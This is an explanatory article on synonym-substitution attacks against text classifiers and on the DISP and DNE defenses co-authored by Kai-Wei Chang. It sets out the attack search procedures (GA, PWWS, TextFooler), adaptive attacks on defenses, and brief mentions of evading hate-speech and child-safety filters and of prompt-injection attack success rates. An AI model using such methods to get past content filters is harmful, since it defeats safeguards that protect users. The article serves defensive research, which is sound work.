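# Kai-Wei Chang's work on defending text classifiers against synonym-substitution attacks

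## What is a synonym-substitution attack, and how is a defense against it tested?

A synonym-substitution attack makes a text classifier give a wrong answer by replacing a few words of a text with near-synonyms. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) took a film review containing the sentence "Ah man this movie was funny as hell, yet strange". Their classifier labeled the review positive with 96.72% confidence. When they changed only "funny" to "laughable", it labeled the review negative with 74.78% confidence. "Laughable" is less kind than "funny", but the reviewer goes on to recommend the film highly, so a human reader would still take the review as praise.

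A classifier is a program that assigns each text one label from a fixed list, here positive or negative. It first converts each word into a word embedding, a vector of numbers that represents the word. The vectors for "funny" and "laughable" differ, and in this case the difference was enough to change the label. The altered review is an adversarial example, an input changed so that a model gets it wrong although a human would judge it as before. The replacements an attacker may use for a word are called its synonym set. Ren and colleagues took theirs from WordNet, a large lexical database of English. Other attackers use the words whose embeddings are closest to that of the original word.

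### Chang's part in the research

Kai-Wei Chang, a computer science professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), has worked on both synonym-substitution attacks and defenses against them. Chang and five others wrote *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018), which uses a genetic algorithm to search for damaging synonyms. Later researchers call this attack GA. Chang then co-wrote papers on two defenses, neither as first author. DISP (2019) finds and replaces suspicious words before classification. *Defense against Synonym Substitution-based Adversarial Attacks via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) presents DNE, which trains the classifier on blends of each word with its synonyms. Chang also co-wrote a 2021 benchmark of such defenses and a 2020 paper on proving the robustness of transformers,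 the type of network behind current language models. Chang's homepage, which has entries from 2026, lists robustness under "Trustworthy AI", alongside newer work on multimodal models, agents and reasoning.

In November 2021 Chang taught a tutorial on the subject with He He, Robin Jia and Sameer Singh at EMNLP, a large conference on natural language processing. The tutorial's abstract, *Robustness and Adversarial Examples in Natural Language Processing* (Chang, He and colleagues, 2021), argued that robustness matters. Systems whose benchmark scores suggested they were as capable as people at some language tasks still failed after small changes to the input. People who post hateful messages have a motive to look for such changes, because they want to get past the filters that flag them. A system that does well on average can also make a rare, serious error without being attacked. In 2017 Facebook's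 translation system rendered an Arabic post saying "Good morning" as a Hebrew phrase meaning "Attack them", and Israeli police held the man who had written it for several hours. The abstract used the case to argue that developers should test on worst cases as well as typical ones.

### Why training on every version is impossible

The obvious remedy is to train the classifier on all the altered texts, each with its correct label, but there are too many of them. Because the word choices are independent, a review with 20 replaceable words and 5 options for each, counting the original word, has 5^20 versions, or about 95 trillion. A computer that processed a million versions a second would need about three years for that single review.

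Actual reviews tend to have far more possible versions. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) adapted their synonym sets from those of GA and counted the versions these allowed for each review in IMDB, a standard collection of film reviews. The median was 10^31 and the maximum 10^271.

Training on a sample of the versions has had mixed results. Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 adversarial examples to their training data and trained a new model from scratch. It classified nearly all of them correctly but was no more robust than the original model when they attacked it on test reviews. Ren and colleagues did see an improvement from training on their own adversarial examples. In experiments by Jia and colleagues, data augmentation raised accuracy on adversarially altered IMDB reviews from 8% to 35%.

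### How an attacker searches

An attacker cannot try all 95 trillion versions either, but needs only one that the model mislabels. Attackers usually query the model by sending it a text and reading the label and confidence score it returns. They keep a swap if it lowers the score of the correct label.

GA runs this search on a population of 60 altered copies of the text. The program alters a copy in these steps:

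- It picks a word at random, favoring words with many near neighbors and skipping common articles and prepositions.
- It lists the word's eight nearest neighbors in a set of embeddings adjusted so that neighbors are synonyms, and drops any that lie too far away.
- It uses a language model to keep the four candidates that best fit the surrounding words.
- It inserts the candidate that most raises the classifier's score for the wrong label.

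If the classifier mislabels any of the 60 copies, the attack has succeeded. Otherwise, the program keeps the highest-scoring copy unchanged and makes 59 new ones. For each new copy, it picks two parents from the existing copies, favoring those with higher scores, takes each word at random from one parent or the other, and makes one more swap. It stops after 20 rounds and may change at most 20% of the words in a film review.

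Alzantot and colleagues tried GA on 1,000 reviews that their classifier had labeled correctly. It flipped the label on 97% of them, changing 14.7% of the words on average. In one review, "terrible acting, terrible plot" became "horrific acting, horrific plot". Together with three similar swaps, this changed the label from negative to positive, although "horrific" is no milder than "terrible". The researchers also showed 100 adversarial examples to 20 volunteers, whose labels matched the original sentiment 92.3% of the time.

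PWWS, the attack behind the "laughable" example, is a greedy search: it settles one word at a time and never goes back. For each word i the program tries every synonym and keeps the one that most reduces the probability of the correct label. Call that reduction ΔP(i). It then measures the word's saliency S(i), which is how far the same probability falls when an "unknown" marker takes the word's place. The product

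H(i) = softmax(S)(i) × ΔP(i)

gives each word its priority, where softmax turns the saliencies into positive weights that add up to one. The program makes the replacements in descending order of H until the label changes. On IMDB, PWWS cut the accuracy of one recurrent network from 84.86% to 2.00% while replacing only 3.38% of the words.

TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), is also greedy. It ranks words by how much deleting each one changes the prediction. Starting with the highest-ranked word, it considers up to 50 synonyms, keeps those with the same part of speech, and uses a separate similarity model to discard any that change the sentence's meaning too much. If any remaining candidates flip the label, it picks the one closest in meaning to the original. Otherwise, it uses the one that lowers the classifier's confidence most and moves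 on to the next word. Against BERT, a widely used pretrained language model, the attack needed an average of 1,134 queries per IMDB review.

None of the three is the strongest search available. *Searching for a Search Method* (2020) compared search algorithms in 15 experiments. GA had a higher success rate than a beam search that keeps the eight best partial solutions at each step in only one of them, and it used more queries in 11. Plain greedy search beat PWWS by 2.5% on average. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020), the preprint of the DNE paper, Chang and the other authors noted that GA's language-model filter removes 65% of the candidate words on average. A classifier may therefore look sturdier against GA than against PWWS simply because GA has fewer words to choose from.

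### Threat models and measures

A claim that a classifier is robust means little without a description of the attacker. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) asked everyone who proposes a defense to state a threat model, a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In the attacks above, the attacker wants the classifier to output a wrong label and can replace words with others from a synonym set, sometimes only up to a fixed share of the text. The attacker sees the model's labels and confidence scores but not its internals, which researchers call a black-box setting.

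Carlini and colleagues also held that a defender should assume the attacker knows how the defense works, because a published method will not stay secret. The defender may keep random numbers secret if the system draws new ones for each input. Assumptions about synonyms are less settled, since the attacker and defender may use different lists. In *S-GBT*, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) wrote that many defenses with proofs assume access to the attacker's list, which they said is often unrealistic.

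Two numbers summarize a test. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test texts that the model classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share it still classifies correctly after an attacker has tried to alter each one. When Jin and colleagues used TextFooler to attack BERT on 1,000 IMDB reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6%. A defense should raise accuracy under attack without lowering clean accuracy much. Accuracy under attack is an optimistic measure, because a review counts as safe whenever the attacker's search fails, even if a better search would have found a version that fools the model.

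This is why researchers distinguish empirical from certified defenses. An empirical defense has been tested against attacks, but there is no proof that every allowed attack fails. DISP and DNE are both empirical. A certified defense comes with a proof covering every attack of a stated kind. Jia and colleagues obtained such proofs by drawing a box around the embeddings of all the allowed words and computing, layer by layer, how much the output could change within it. Their models reached 75% accuracy on adversarially altered IMDB reviews. The guarantee holds only for the synonym sets used in the proof. It also depends on the type of network. Bouri and colleagues, for instance, derived their certificates for two older types, LSTMs and convolutional networks.

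### Static tests, rerun attacks and adaptive attacks

For an empirical defense, everything rests on how hard the testers tried. There are roughly three grades of effort.

In a static test, the tester runs an attack against the undefended model and then feeds the resulting adversarial examples to the defended model, so the attacker never interacts with the defense.

In a rerun attack, the tester runs an existing attack on the defended model, so the search responds to that model's outputs. If "laughable" no longer works, the program tries the next synonym. The tester does not change the attack's design. Such tests are still common. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025), for example, used TextFooler, PWWS and a third attack, TextBugger, with the default settings of a public software library.

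*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defined an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the defense is complete, using knowledge of the defense and restricted only by the threat model. For example, if a defense flags unusual words, an adaptive attacker might remove them from the synonym set before starting.

A defense's success in a static test is weak evidence that it will withstand an adaptive attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen published defenses, most of them for image classifiers. Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen, although nearly all of the defenses' developers had already tried adaptive attacks of their own. They pointed out that adversarial examples made on one model often fail on a different model, and that even the best such transfer attacks typically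 succeed less than half the time. A static test takes examples made on the undefended model and tries them on the defended one, so a low attack success rate may only mean that the two models differ.

Two of their cases are relevant to DISP, which relies on detection, and DNE, which relies on randomness. One was a detector that adds random noise to an image and rejects the image if the classifier's scores shift too much. Its reported detection rate was 71.4%. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that standard attacks are recognizable because some produce abnormally confident wrong answers and others stop just past the boundary between two labels, where a little noise restores the original label. They built images whose scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class, and detection fell to 17% for one version of the defense and 10% for another. When they also averaged over the noise while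 building the images, detection fell to 0%, and the classifier still gave a wrong label every time.

The other case was a defense that randomly deletes parts of an image and reconstructs it before classification. An attack that did not account for the randomness reduced the classifier's accuracy to 35%. An attack that averaged over 40 random deletions at each step reduced it to 15%.

The reasoning behind these results also applies to text, because an attack designed without regard to a defense can fail due to obstacles that a better-informed attacker would remove. Carlini and colleagues therefore called resistance to non-adaptive attacks necessary but not sufficient, and counted rerunning existing attacks at default settings among the insufficient tests. The sizes of these drops do not carry over to text, because an attacker can adjust an image by tiny amounts in whatever direction the model's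 gradients indicate but cannot adjust words this way. Tramèr and colleagues also said that the techniques they broke might have some merit, and they found that the classifier inside the second defense had some robustness of its own.

The gap persists in newer systems. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) measured it in defenses against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model processes. On one model, the strongest static attack on each defense succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, while the strongest adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time.

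## How does DISP find and replace altered words, and how well does it work?

DISP repairs a text before it reaches the classifier and leaves the classifier unchanged. In *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification*, Yichao Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2019) presented it as a defense that works with any text classifier. Yi Zhou, who led the later DNE paper, is a different researcher.

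### From suspicious word to repaired text

A text passes through four steps:

1. A discriminator labels every token (a word or part of a word) as altered or unaltered. It runs the text through BERT, which produces a vector T_i of 768 numbers for each token i, reflecting the token's context. It then computes a score for each of the two labels c, w_c · T_i + b_c, and picks the label with the higher score.
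2. For each flagged token, an estimator takes a window of five tokens: the flagged one and two neighbors on each side. It hides the flagged token behind a mask, runs the window through a second BERT and converts the result into 300 numbers. These are its estimate of the original word's embedding.
3. A search finds the word whose embedding lies closest to the estimate, and DISP puts that word in the flagged position.
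4. The classifier reads the repaired text and labels it as usual.

The discriminator and the estimator have separate training losses. To train the discriminator, Zhou and colleagues altered training texts themselves, drawing fresh character-level and word-level changes in each pass through the data, so they knew the right label for every token. They minimized the cross-entropy

L_D = −Σ_i log p_i

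where p_i is the probability that the discriminator gives to token i's correct label. The estimator needs no adversarial examples. The researchers slid the five-token window over ordinary text, hid the middle token and minimized the mean squared error

L_E = (1/N) Σ_i ‖e_i − v_i‖²

where e_i is the estimated embedding, v_i is the hidden token's true embedding and N is the number of windows.

DISP replaces an altered word with one close in meaning to the original, rather than trying to name the exact word as an ordinary language model would. Zhou and colleagues argued that naming the exact word takes more training data than is often available, and that a word of similar meaning is enough for the classifier to get the label right. DISP finds this word quickly by searching a prebuilt graph that links nearby embeddings. The search time grows with the logarithm of the vocabulary size, whereas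 checking every word would take time proportional to the vocabulary size.

The main appeal of this design is that it avoids retraining the classifier, which can be slow and expensive for a large model. Retraining is sometimes impossible. Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, pointed out that a defender may have access to the classifier only through an API, an interface for sending it texts and receiving answers. They also showed that a repair model can protect classifiers that weren't used in its training. Their rewriter, trained to protect a BERT sentiment classifier, raised the share of TextFooler attacks that a different model withstood from 5.0% to 25.1%.

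DISP makes classification slower and the system larger because it adds two BERT-sized networks to the classifier. In *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice*, Bao, Wang and Zhao (2021) measured 38.9 milliseconds per text with DISP, compared with 15.7 for BERT alone, and 330 million parameters, compared with 110 million.

### The original tests

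Zhou and colleagues tested DISP with a BERT classifier on two collections of film reviews. SST-2 consists of extracts averaging 19 words, while IMDB reviews average 262. They used five attacks. Three changed characters by inserting a letter, deleting one or swapping two neighboring letters. The other two replaced whole words. The "random" attack used any word as the replacement, and "embed" used one of the ten words nearest to the original in embedding space.

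The "embed" attack is the closest to synonym substitution, but words with similar embeddings are not always synonyms. In the paper's example, the attack changes "Old-form moviemaking at its best" to "Old-form moviemaking at its way". A human reader could not tell that the second version is praise, so it is not an adversarial example in the strict sense.

For each test text, the researchers made 50 altered versions and kept one that changed the model's prediction. If none did, they kept the version on which the model was least confident. The test appears to be static, since nothing in the paper suggests that the selection took DISP into account. The instructions for joey1993's *BERT Defender*, the code released with the paper, also suggest a static test, because the user attacks the test data before running DISP on the resulting file.

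Fifty tries is also a light attack. BERT still classified 86.2% of IMDB reviews correctly under "embed", far more than under TextFooler.

The table gives accuracy in percent for "embed" and for unaltered texts. The spelling corrector, like DISP, changes only the input. The other two baselines retrain BERT on altered texts. Data augmentation uses a fixed set of these texts, while adversarial training uses new ones in each pass.

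| Defense | SST-2, clean | SST-2, "embed" | IMDB, clean | IMDB, "embed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 65.6 | 94.3 | 86.2 |
| Spelling corrector | 91.7 | 70.0 | 91.9 | 87.5 |
| Data augmentation | 91.7 | 76.8 | 93.9 | 87.6 |
| Adversarial training | 91.9 | 76.5 | 90.0 | 88.2 |
| DISP | 92.3 | 77.8 | 93.8 | 93.5 |

DISP did best under attack on both datasets, though on SST-2 it beat simple data augmentation by only one point. It barely reduced performance on clean texts.

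### Missed words and bad replacements

On SST-2, DISP recovered 12 of the 27 points that BERT lost to "embed". To find the source of the remaining loss, Zhou and colleagues let the discriminator flag words as before but replaced each flagged word with the original. Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 79.2%, so replacement errors had lowered it by only 1.4 points. The result was still 13 points below the clean accuracy of 92.3%, and most of this gap must come from altered words that the discriminator missed. The discriminator found 55% of the altered words, and 48% of the words it flagged had been altered. Its F1 score, which combines these two rates, was 0.51.

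The results were different for misspellings. When the attack inserted a letter, accuracy with DISP was 82.8%, and using the true original words as replacements would have raised it to 87.7%. Replacement errors therefore lowered accuracy by about five points, probably because the estimator hides the misspelled word and so cannot use its remaining correct letters. A spelling corrector alone reached 90.8%, and running it before DISP gave 91.3%.

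A bad replacement by DISP can cause the classifier to mislabel a text. In one example from the paper, the altered text read "a painfulily funtny ode to gbad behavior". DISP restored "painfully" but turned the misspelled "funny" into "silly" and "bad" into "one", and the classifier then labeled a positive text negative. Zhou and colleagues blamed the other misspellings, which had spoiled the context the estimator relies on. In another example, "My reaction in a word: disapponitment", DISP replaced the last word with "that", removing the only sign of the writer's opinion.

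DISP does not need to train on the same texts as the classifier it protects. When the researchers trained it on IMDB and used it on SST-2, its average accuracy over the five attacks was 80.1%, compared with 80.8% for the version trained on SST-2. Under the "embed" attack, the figures were 76.8% and 77.8%. Both datasets contain film reviews, so this test is only weak evidence that DISP would work on texts about a subject it wasn't trained on.

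They also tested DISP on judging whether an English sentence is linguistically acceptable, a task in which exact wording matters more. BERT's accuracy fell from 85.2% to 8.2% under "embed", and DISP raised it to 51.1%. But an altered word can make a sentence unacceptable, so some of BERT's "errors" may have been correct judgments of the altered text.

### The unexplained recovery on IMDB

The IMDB results are harder to understand. Under the "embed" attack, the discriminator found only 21% of the altered words, and only 20% of the words it flagged were altered, for an F1 score of 0.20. Yet accuracy rose from 86.2% to 93.5%, less than a point below accuracy on unaltered text.

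Zhou and colleagues attributed this result to the extra context in long reviews, which they said helps DISP recover the words. But better recovery cannot help with the four-fifths of altered words that DISP never flagged. The estimator also uses only two neighboring words on each side, however long the review is, and its average error was larger on IMDB (0.103) than on SST-2 (0.044). Across the five attacks, better detection did not consistently lead to higher accuracy after repair. "Embed" had the lowest detection score but the highest accuracy, while letter insertion had a detection F1 score of 0.65 and an accuracy of 93.1%.

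Another possible explanation is that almost any further change to an adversarial example may undo it. Wang, Xiong and He (2021), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, attacked a news classifier with TextFooler and then blanked out random words in the altered texts. With 40% of the words blanked out, the classifier labeled about half of these texts correctly. In one of their examples, DISP replaced only two of the altered words, neither with the original, and the classifier still gave the correct label.

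This fits the IMDB result only in part. Judging from the detection figures, DISP flagged about as many words as the attack had altered, far fewer than 40% of a review. A control that replaced the same number of randomly chosen words would have helped settle the matter, but Zhou and colleagues did not report one.

### A simpler rule does better

In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) tested DISP against real synonym-substitution attacks, including GA and PWWS, and compared it with their own method, FGWS, which needs no trained detector.

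FGWS is based on the observation that attacks tend to replace common words with rarer ones. When GA attacked RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, on IMDB, the natural log of a word's count in the training data averaged 6.5 for the replaced words and 3.7 for the substitutes. These values correspond to about 665 and 40 occurrences.

The method picks out every word whose frequency lies below a threshold δ. For each one it collects the WordNet synonyms and the nearest neighbors in a set of embeddings, and takes the most frequent of them if that is more common than the word itself. This turns the text X into a new text X′. If y is the label that the classifier gave to X, and f(X)_y is its confidence in that label, FGWS treats X as adversarial when

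f(X)_y − f(X′)_y > γ

The method flags a text when replacing its rare words with common ones makes the classifier much less confident in its answer. Mozes and colleagues set the threshold γ so that the method flagged at most 10% of the unaltered texts in a validation set.

In their worked example, PWWS changed "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", and RoBERTa classified it as negative. FGWS restored both "smart" and "sweet". DISP changed "impertinent" to "little", left "odoriferous" alone and needlessly changed "a" to "the". DISP's changes still returned the label to positive, but with 79.3% confidence, compared with 99.9% for FGWS.

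This was again a static test. The table shows the percentage of texts that RoBERTa classified correctly:

| Dataset and attack | No defense | DISP | FGWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, GA | 47.7 | 74.1 | 80.6 |
| IMDB, PWWS | 41.0 | 68.7 | 75.4 |
| SST-2, GA | 40.8 | 60.1 | 61.7 |
| SST-2, PWWS | 57.4 | 71.0 | 78.2 |

DISP helps against real synonym substitutions, but FGWS, which uses a frequency rule, helps more. Part of FGWS's advantage under PWWS attacks may come from the fact that FGWS and PWWS both look for words in WordNet. GA does not use WordNet, and under GA attacks on SST-2, FGWS beat DISP by only 1.6 points.

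DISP and FGWS raised false alarms at almost the same rate. On IMDB, DISP flagged 9.4% of unaltered reviews and FGWS 9.3%; on SST-2 the rates were 11.9% and 11.4%. When attacks are rare, rates this high mean that most flagged reviews are false alarms. If 10 of every 1,000 IMDB reviews were adversarial, DISP would catch about 7 of them, at the detection rate measured for GA, and also flag about 93 ordinary reviews.

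A false alarm does less harm if the system repairs the text than if it rejects it, but repairs can still reduce accuracy on unaltered text. Bao and colleagues found that DISP lowered BERT's clean accuracy from 84.0% to 76.3% on MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. On IMDB, DISP lowered clean accuracy by only 0.7 points and raised accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 12.4% to 82.0%.

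Wang and colleagues confirmed the ranking in static tests with three datasets, three classifiers and five attacks, where FGWS had higher average accuracy than DISP in all nine pairings of dataset and classifier. *ADDMU* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2022), which Chang co-wrote, also describes FGWS as surpassing DISP. Gupta and colleagues wanted to include DISP in their comparison but could not get its released code to run.

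Mozes and colleagues conceded that DISP is more general, because it also covers character-level attacks, while FGWS handles only word substitutions. FGWS also depends on attackers continuing to choose rare words, and it helped little when Wang and colleagues let the attacker query it.

Newer detectors have since outperformed DISP, FGWS and other older methods, according to Tuck and Verma (2026), who used two of the newer detectors as baselines in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*. *ExplainableGuard* (2025) also finds and repairs suspicious words, using a large language model for both steps and to explain its changes. In one case it identified "gurl" as a deliberate misspelling of "girl", likely meant to get past a child-safety filter.

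## How does DNE train a classifier on blends of synonyms, and what did it achieve?

DNE (Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble) trains the classifier so that swapping synonyms affects its predictions less, and unlike DISP, it doesn't alter the text. Yi Zhou and colleagues from Fudan University in Shanghai and UCLA published it in August 2021 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

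A classifier represents words as embeddings, so a word and its synonyms are a small set of points in space. Training on individual swaps covers only a few combinations of these points. Zhou and colleagues wanted the classifier to be right everywhere in the points' convex hull, the set of all their weighted averages. Because the hull includes every synonym, a classifier that gave the correct label for every combination of points from the hulls of a text's words would withstand every allowed swap.

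### Blending a word with its synonyms

During training, DNE replaces the embedding of each word x_i with a random blend:

ν(x_i) = Σ_j β_j **x**_j, where β_j ≥ 0 and Σ_j β_j = 1

Here **x**_j is the embedding of the j-th word in the synonym set, which includes x_i itself, and β_j is that word's weight. Suppose a word has the embedding (1, 0) and its two synonyms have (3, 0) and (1, 2). With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the blend is

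0.5 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (3, 0) + 0.2 × (1, 2) = (1.6, 0.4)

The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random lists of non-negative numbers that add up to one. The distribution has a parameter α_j for each word, and the word's average weight is α_j divided by the sum of all the parameters. When the parameters are close to zero, nearly all the weight falls on one word, so the blend resembles an ordinary swap. When they are very large, every blend is close to the plain average of the embeddings. When they all equal 1, every combination of weights is equally likely.

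A text made of such blends does not correspond to any real sentence, and Zhou and colleagues called it a virtual sentence. The classifier learns to give it the original text's label, using the usual cross-entropy loss.

The hull is smaller than the box that Jia and colleagues used in their certified method, interval bound propagation (IBP), because a box's limits are easy to pass from layer to layer. In the example, the hull is a triangle with an area of 2, and the box is a square with an area of 4. The box includes the corner (3, 2), which no blend of the three words can produce. Dong, Ji and colleagues, who developed a separate defense based on convex hulls in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (2021), noted that the unnecessary space in the box can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The embeddings in DNE's text classification tests had 300 dimensions.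 Zhou and colleagues argued that the box may include unrelated words, which lowers clean accuracy.

### Synonyms of synonyms

A classifier trained only on blends from each word's own hull may still misclassify attacked text. Suppose a reviewer writes "funny" and an attacker changes it to "laughable". At prediction time, DNE receives only "laughable" and blends it with the synonyms of "laughable", perhaps "ridiculous" and "absurd". These blends may lie outside the hull of "funny", where the classifier wasn't trained to give the right answer.

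DNE therefore trains on a larger hull that also includes the synonyms of each synonym. This is risky because meaning drifts along a chain of synonyms. When Jia and colleagues grouped all the words that such chains connect, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary were in one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

DNE stops after two links and gives the more distant words less weight. The Dirichlet parameter is 1.0 for the word and its synonyms and 0.5 for synonyms of synonyms, so each synonym of a synonym gets half as much weight on average. Together, these distant words can still outweigh the nearer ones if there are enough of them. For a word with eight synonyms and 20 synonyms of synonyms, the parameters add up to 9 for the word and its synonyms and 10 for the distant words, so the distant words make up slightly more than half of the average blend.

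Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) faced a similar choice in *SAFER*, a certified defense that replaces words at random and takes a vote over the classifier's predictions on the resulting copies. They also built their replacement lists from chains of synonyms. For one network, they certified 65.6% of IMDB reviews with at most 20 words per list and 81.2% with at most 100. With a limit of 1,000, the figure fell to 65.1% because the replacements were so loosely related to the original words that clean accuracy was only 67.5%.

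### Searching for the worst blend

Random blends may miss the places where the classifier is weakest, so DNE also searches for them. It writes the weights as β = softmax(η), starting from η = log β, and changes η in the direction that lowers the probability p of the correct label:

η ← η − ε g / ‖g‖₂, where g = ∂ log p / ∂η

The step size is ε. Because softmax always gives positive weights that add up to one, the search can never leave the hull.

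The formula printed in the paper instead subtracts only ε‖g‖₂, a single number. Subtracting the same number from every entry of η doesn't change the softmax weights, so the printed step would do nothing. Zhou and colleagues presumably meant to divide the gradient by its norm, as Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) did in *Searching for an Effective Defender* when they wrote out the step for related training methods.

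In the example, if g/‖g‖₂ is (0.71, 0, −0.71) and ε is 1, the weights change from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to about 0.26, 0.32 and 0.43. The blend moves from (1.6, 0.4) to about (1.63, 0.85), which is still inside the triangle.

DNE takes three steps from each random starting point and trains on the blends from every step. Zhou and colleagues described the steps as small but listed a step size of 10. In the example, a step of 10 would put 99.9% of the weight on the third word. The steps would be much smaller if the norm covered all the words of a review at once, but Zhou and colleagues did not specify whether it did.

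### Moving the synonyms together

Training also adjusts the embeddings. Because a blend is a weighted sum, each training step gives every word in it a share of the correction proportional to its weight (50%, 30% and 20% for the first blend in the example), so the whole hull shifts together.

Ordinary adversarial training picks one damaging synonym and updates only that word's embedding. Zhou and colleagues argued that this distorts the synonyms' relative positions and makes training slower and less stable. They suspected this was why the developers of IBP defenses kept their word embeddings fixed. Jia and colleagues did keep the pretrained embeddings fixed, but they trained an extra layer on top of them, and without it they could certify at most 52.2% of reviews.

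### Sixteen copies at prediction time

To classify a new text, DNE makes 16 random copies of it, blending each word with its synonyms but not with synonyms of synonyms. The classifier processes each copy, and DNE averages the resulting probabilities, giving confident copies more weight. If y is the most probable label for a copy, the weight of the copy is

w = Σ_{c≠y} (p_y − p_c)³

With two labels, a copy whose top label has a probability of 90% gets a weight of 0.8³ = 0.512, and a copy whose top label has a probability of 60% gets 0.2³ = 0.008, so the first counts 64 times as much. If one copy gave "positive" a probability of 90% and the other 15 gave "negative" 60%, DNE would label the text positive.

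At the start of their paper, Zhou and colleagues defined a different classifier, which picks the label that random copies receive most often and would label the same text negative.

### Results on film reviews and news

Zhou and colleagues compared DNE with three other defenses:

- Adversarial training adds adversarial examples to the training data.
- IBP trains the classifier to keep the worst result within the box small.
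- Random replacement swaps each word for a random synonym, both in training and in 16 copies at prediction time. Zhou and colleagues designed it to find out whether blending does better than plain swapping.

Zhou and colleagues ran PWWS and GA on 1,000 test texts per dataset, using GA both with and without its language-model filter. They appear to have rerun the attacks against DNE without adapting them, since they did not describe any changes to deal with its randomness.

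The table gives accuracy in percent on IMDB for an LSTM, which reads a text word by word:

| Defense | Clean | PWWS | GA with filter | GA without filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.6 | 2.5 | 14.6 | 0.2 |
| Adversarial training | 85.6 | 35.4 | 56.6 | 32.0 |
| IBP | 76.8 | 72.2 | 64.7 | 64.3 |
| Random replacement | 88.5 | 71.5 | 56.0 | 35.5 |
| DNE | 87.5 | 84.0 | 84.3 | 82.8 |

The paper's text gives 82.2% for DNE and 8.1% for random replacement in the last column. The 8.1% is an older result left over from the preprint, *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*.

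DNE beat IBP by 18.5 points under the unfiltered GA attack and had much higher clean accuracy. Its lead over adversarial training was 50.8 points for the LSTM but only 5.8 for a convolutional network and 1.8 for a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order. DNE also had lower clean accuracy than adversarial training on the convolutional network (84.4% against 87.0%) and the bag-of-words model (84.5% against 86.4%), although Zhou and colleagues wrote that DNE did better on clean data.

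On AG News, a collection of short news texts in four categories, DNE lost little accuracy to the attacks. The LSTM trained with DNE scored 92.0% on clean texts and 89.4% under the unfiltered GA attack, which reduced the undefended LSTM to 11.9%. Zhou and colleagues thought AG News was easier to defend because its texts are shorter, averaging 43 words against 255 for IMDB, which gives an attacker fewer words to change.

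For all three networks on IMDB, the IBP figures for GA with the filter are identical to those Jia and colleagues had published. Zhou and colleagues may have copied them instead of running the attack again, in which case the two defenses probably faced different random samples of reviews. The gaps between the defenses are too large for a difference in samples to explain.

Dong and colleagues provided some independent support for using hulls. Their defense also uses softmax weights to search for the worst blend. With it, an LSTM reached 79.0% accuracy on IMDB under GA, compared with 64.7% for IBP. They added a penalty that pushes the search toward blends dominated by a single word, since an attacker can only use real words. In one test, the penalty raised accuracy under PWWS from 61.6% to 75.7%.

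### Results with BERT

Zhou and colleagues tested DNE with BERT only on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Accuracy in percent was:

| Defense | Clean | PWWS | GA with filter | GA without filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5 | 42.6 | 56.7 | 19.9 |
| Adversarial training | 89.4 | 68.2 | 79.0 | 58.2 |
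| Random replacement | 89.9 | 72.7 | 42.7 | 27.0 |
| DNE | 90.1 | 71.5 | 80.1 | 62.7 |

There is no row for IBP because Zhou and colleagues considered it an open question whether the method can work with BERT.

DNE did best under both versions of GA, but its lead over adversarial training was at most 4.5 points. Random replacement beat it by 1.2 points under PWWS, but this difference means little because, with 1,000 test texts, chance alone can move an accuracy near 72% by almost three points in either direction. DNE's 0.5-point lead over IBP with a bag-of-words model on SNLI, under the unfiltered GA attack, also means little.

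The weak results for random replacement do not show that SAFER is weak. Zhou and colleagues described their version as a variant of SAFER that used 16 copies instead of 5,000 to make it practical to attack, and it used the attacker's synonym set instead of SAFER's longer lists. Using SAFER, Ye and colleagues certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews with BERT and 81.16% with a convolutional network. DNE's convolutional network reached only 77.8% under the unfiltered GA attack, even though certification is the harder test. The two papers used different synonym sets, so this does not establish that SAFER is better, but it weakens the DNE paper's conclusion that DNE outperformed "all existing empirical and certified defenses" by a significant margin.

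### Which parts matter

Zhou and colleagues removed one part of DNE at a time and tested the convolutional network on IMDB reviews they had set aside for validation. The first row shows accuracy in percent and the others show the change in points:

| Version | Clean | PWWS | GA with filter | GA without filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DNE | 86.2 | 81.4 | 79.4 | 75.4 |
| No synonyms of synonyms | −0.1 | −14.2 | −24.0 | −45.0 |
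| No search for worst blends | +1.6 | −7.8 | −19.8 | −34.6 |
| No joint updating | 0.0 | −4.2 | −9.0 | −12.8 |
| No ensemble | −0.4 | −1.8 | −7.0 | −9.4 |

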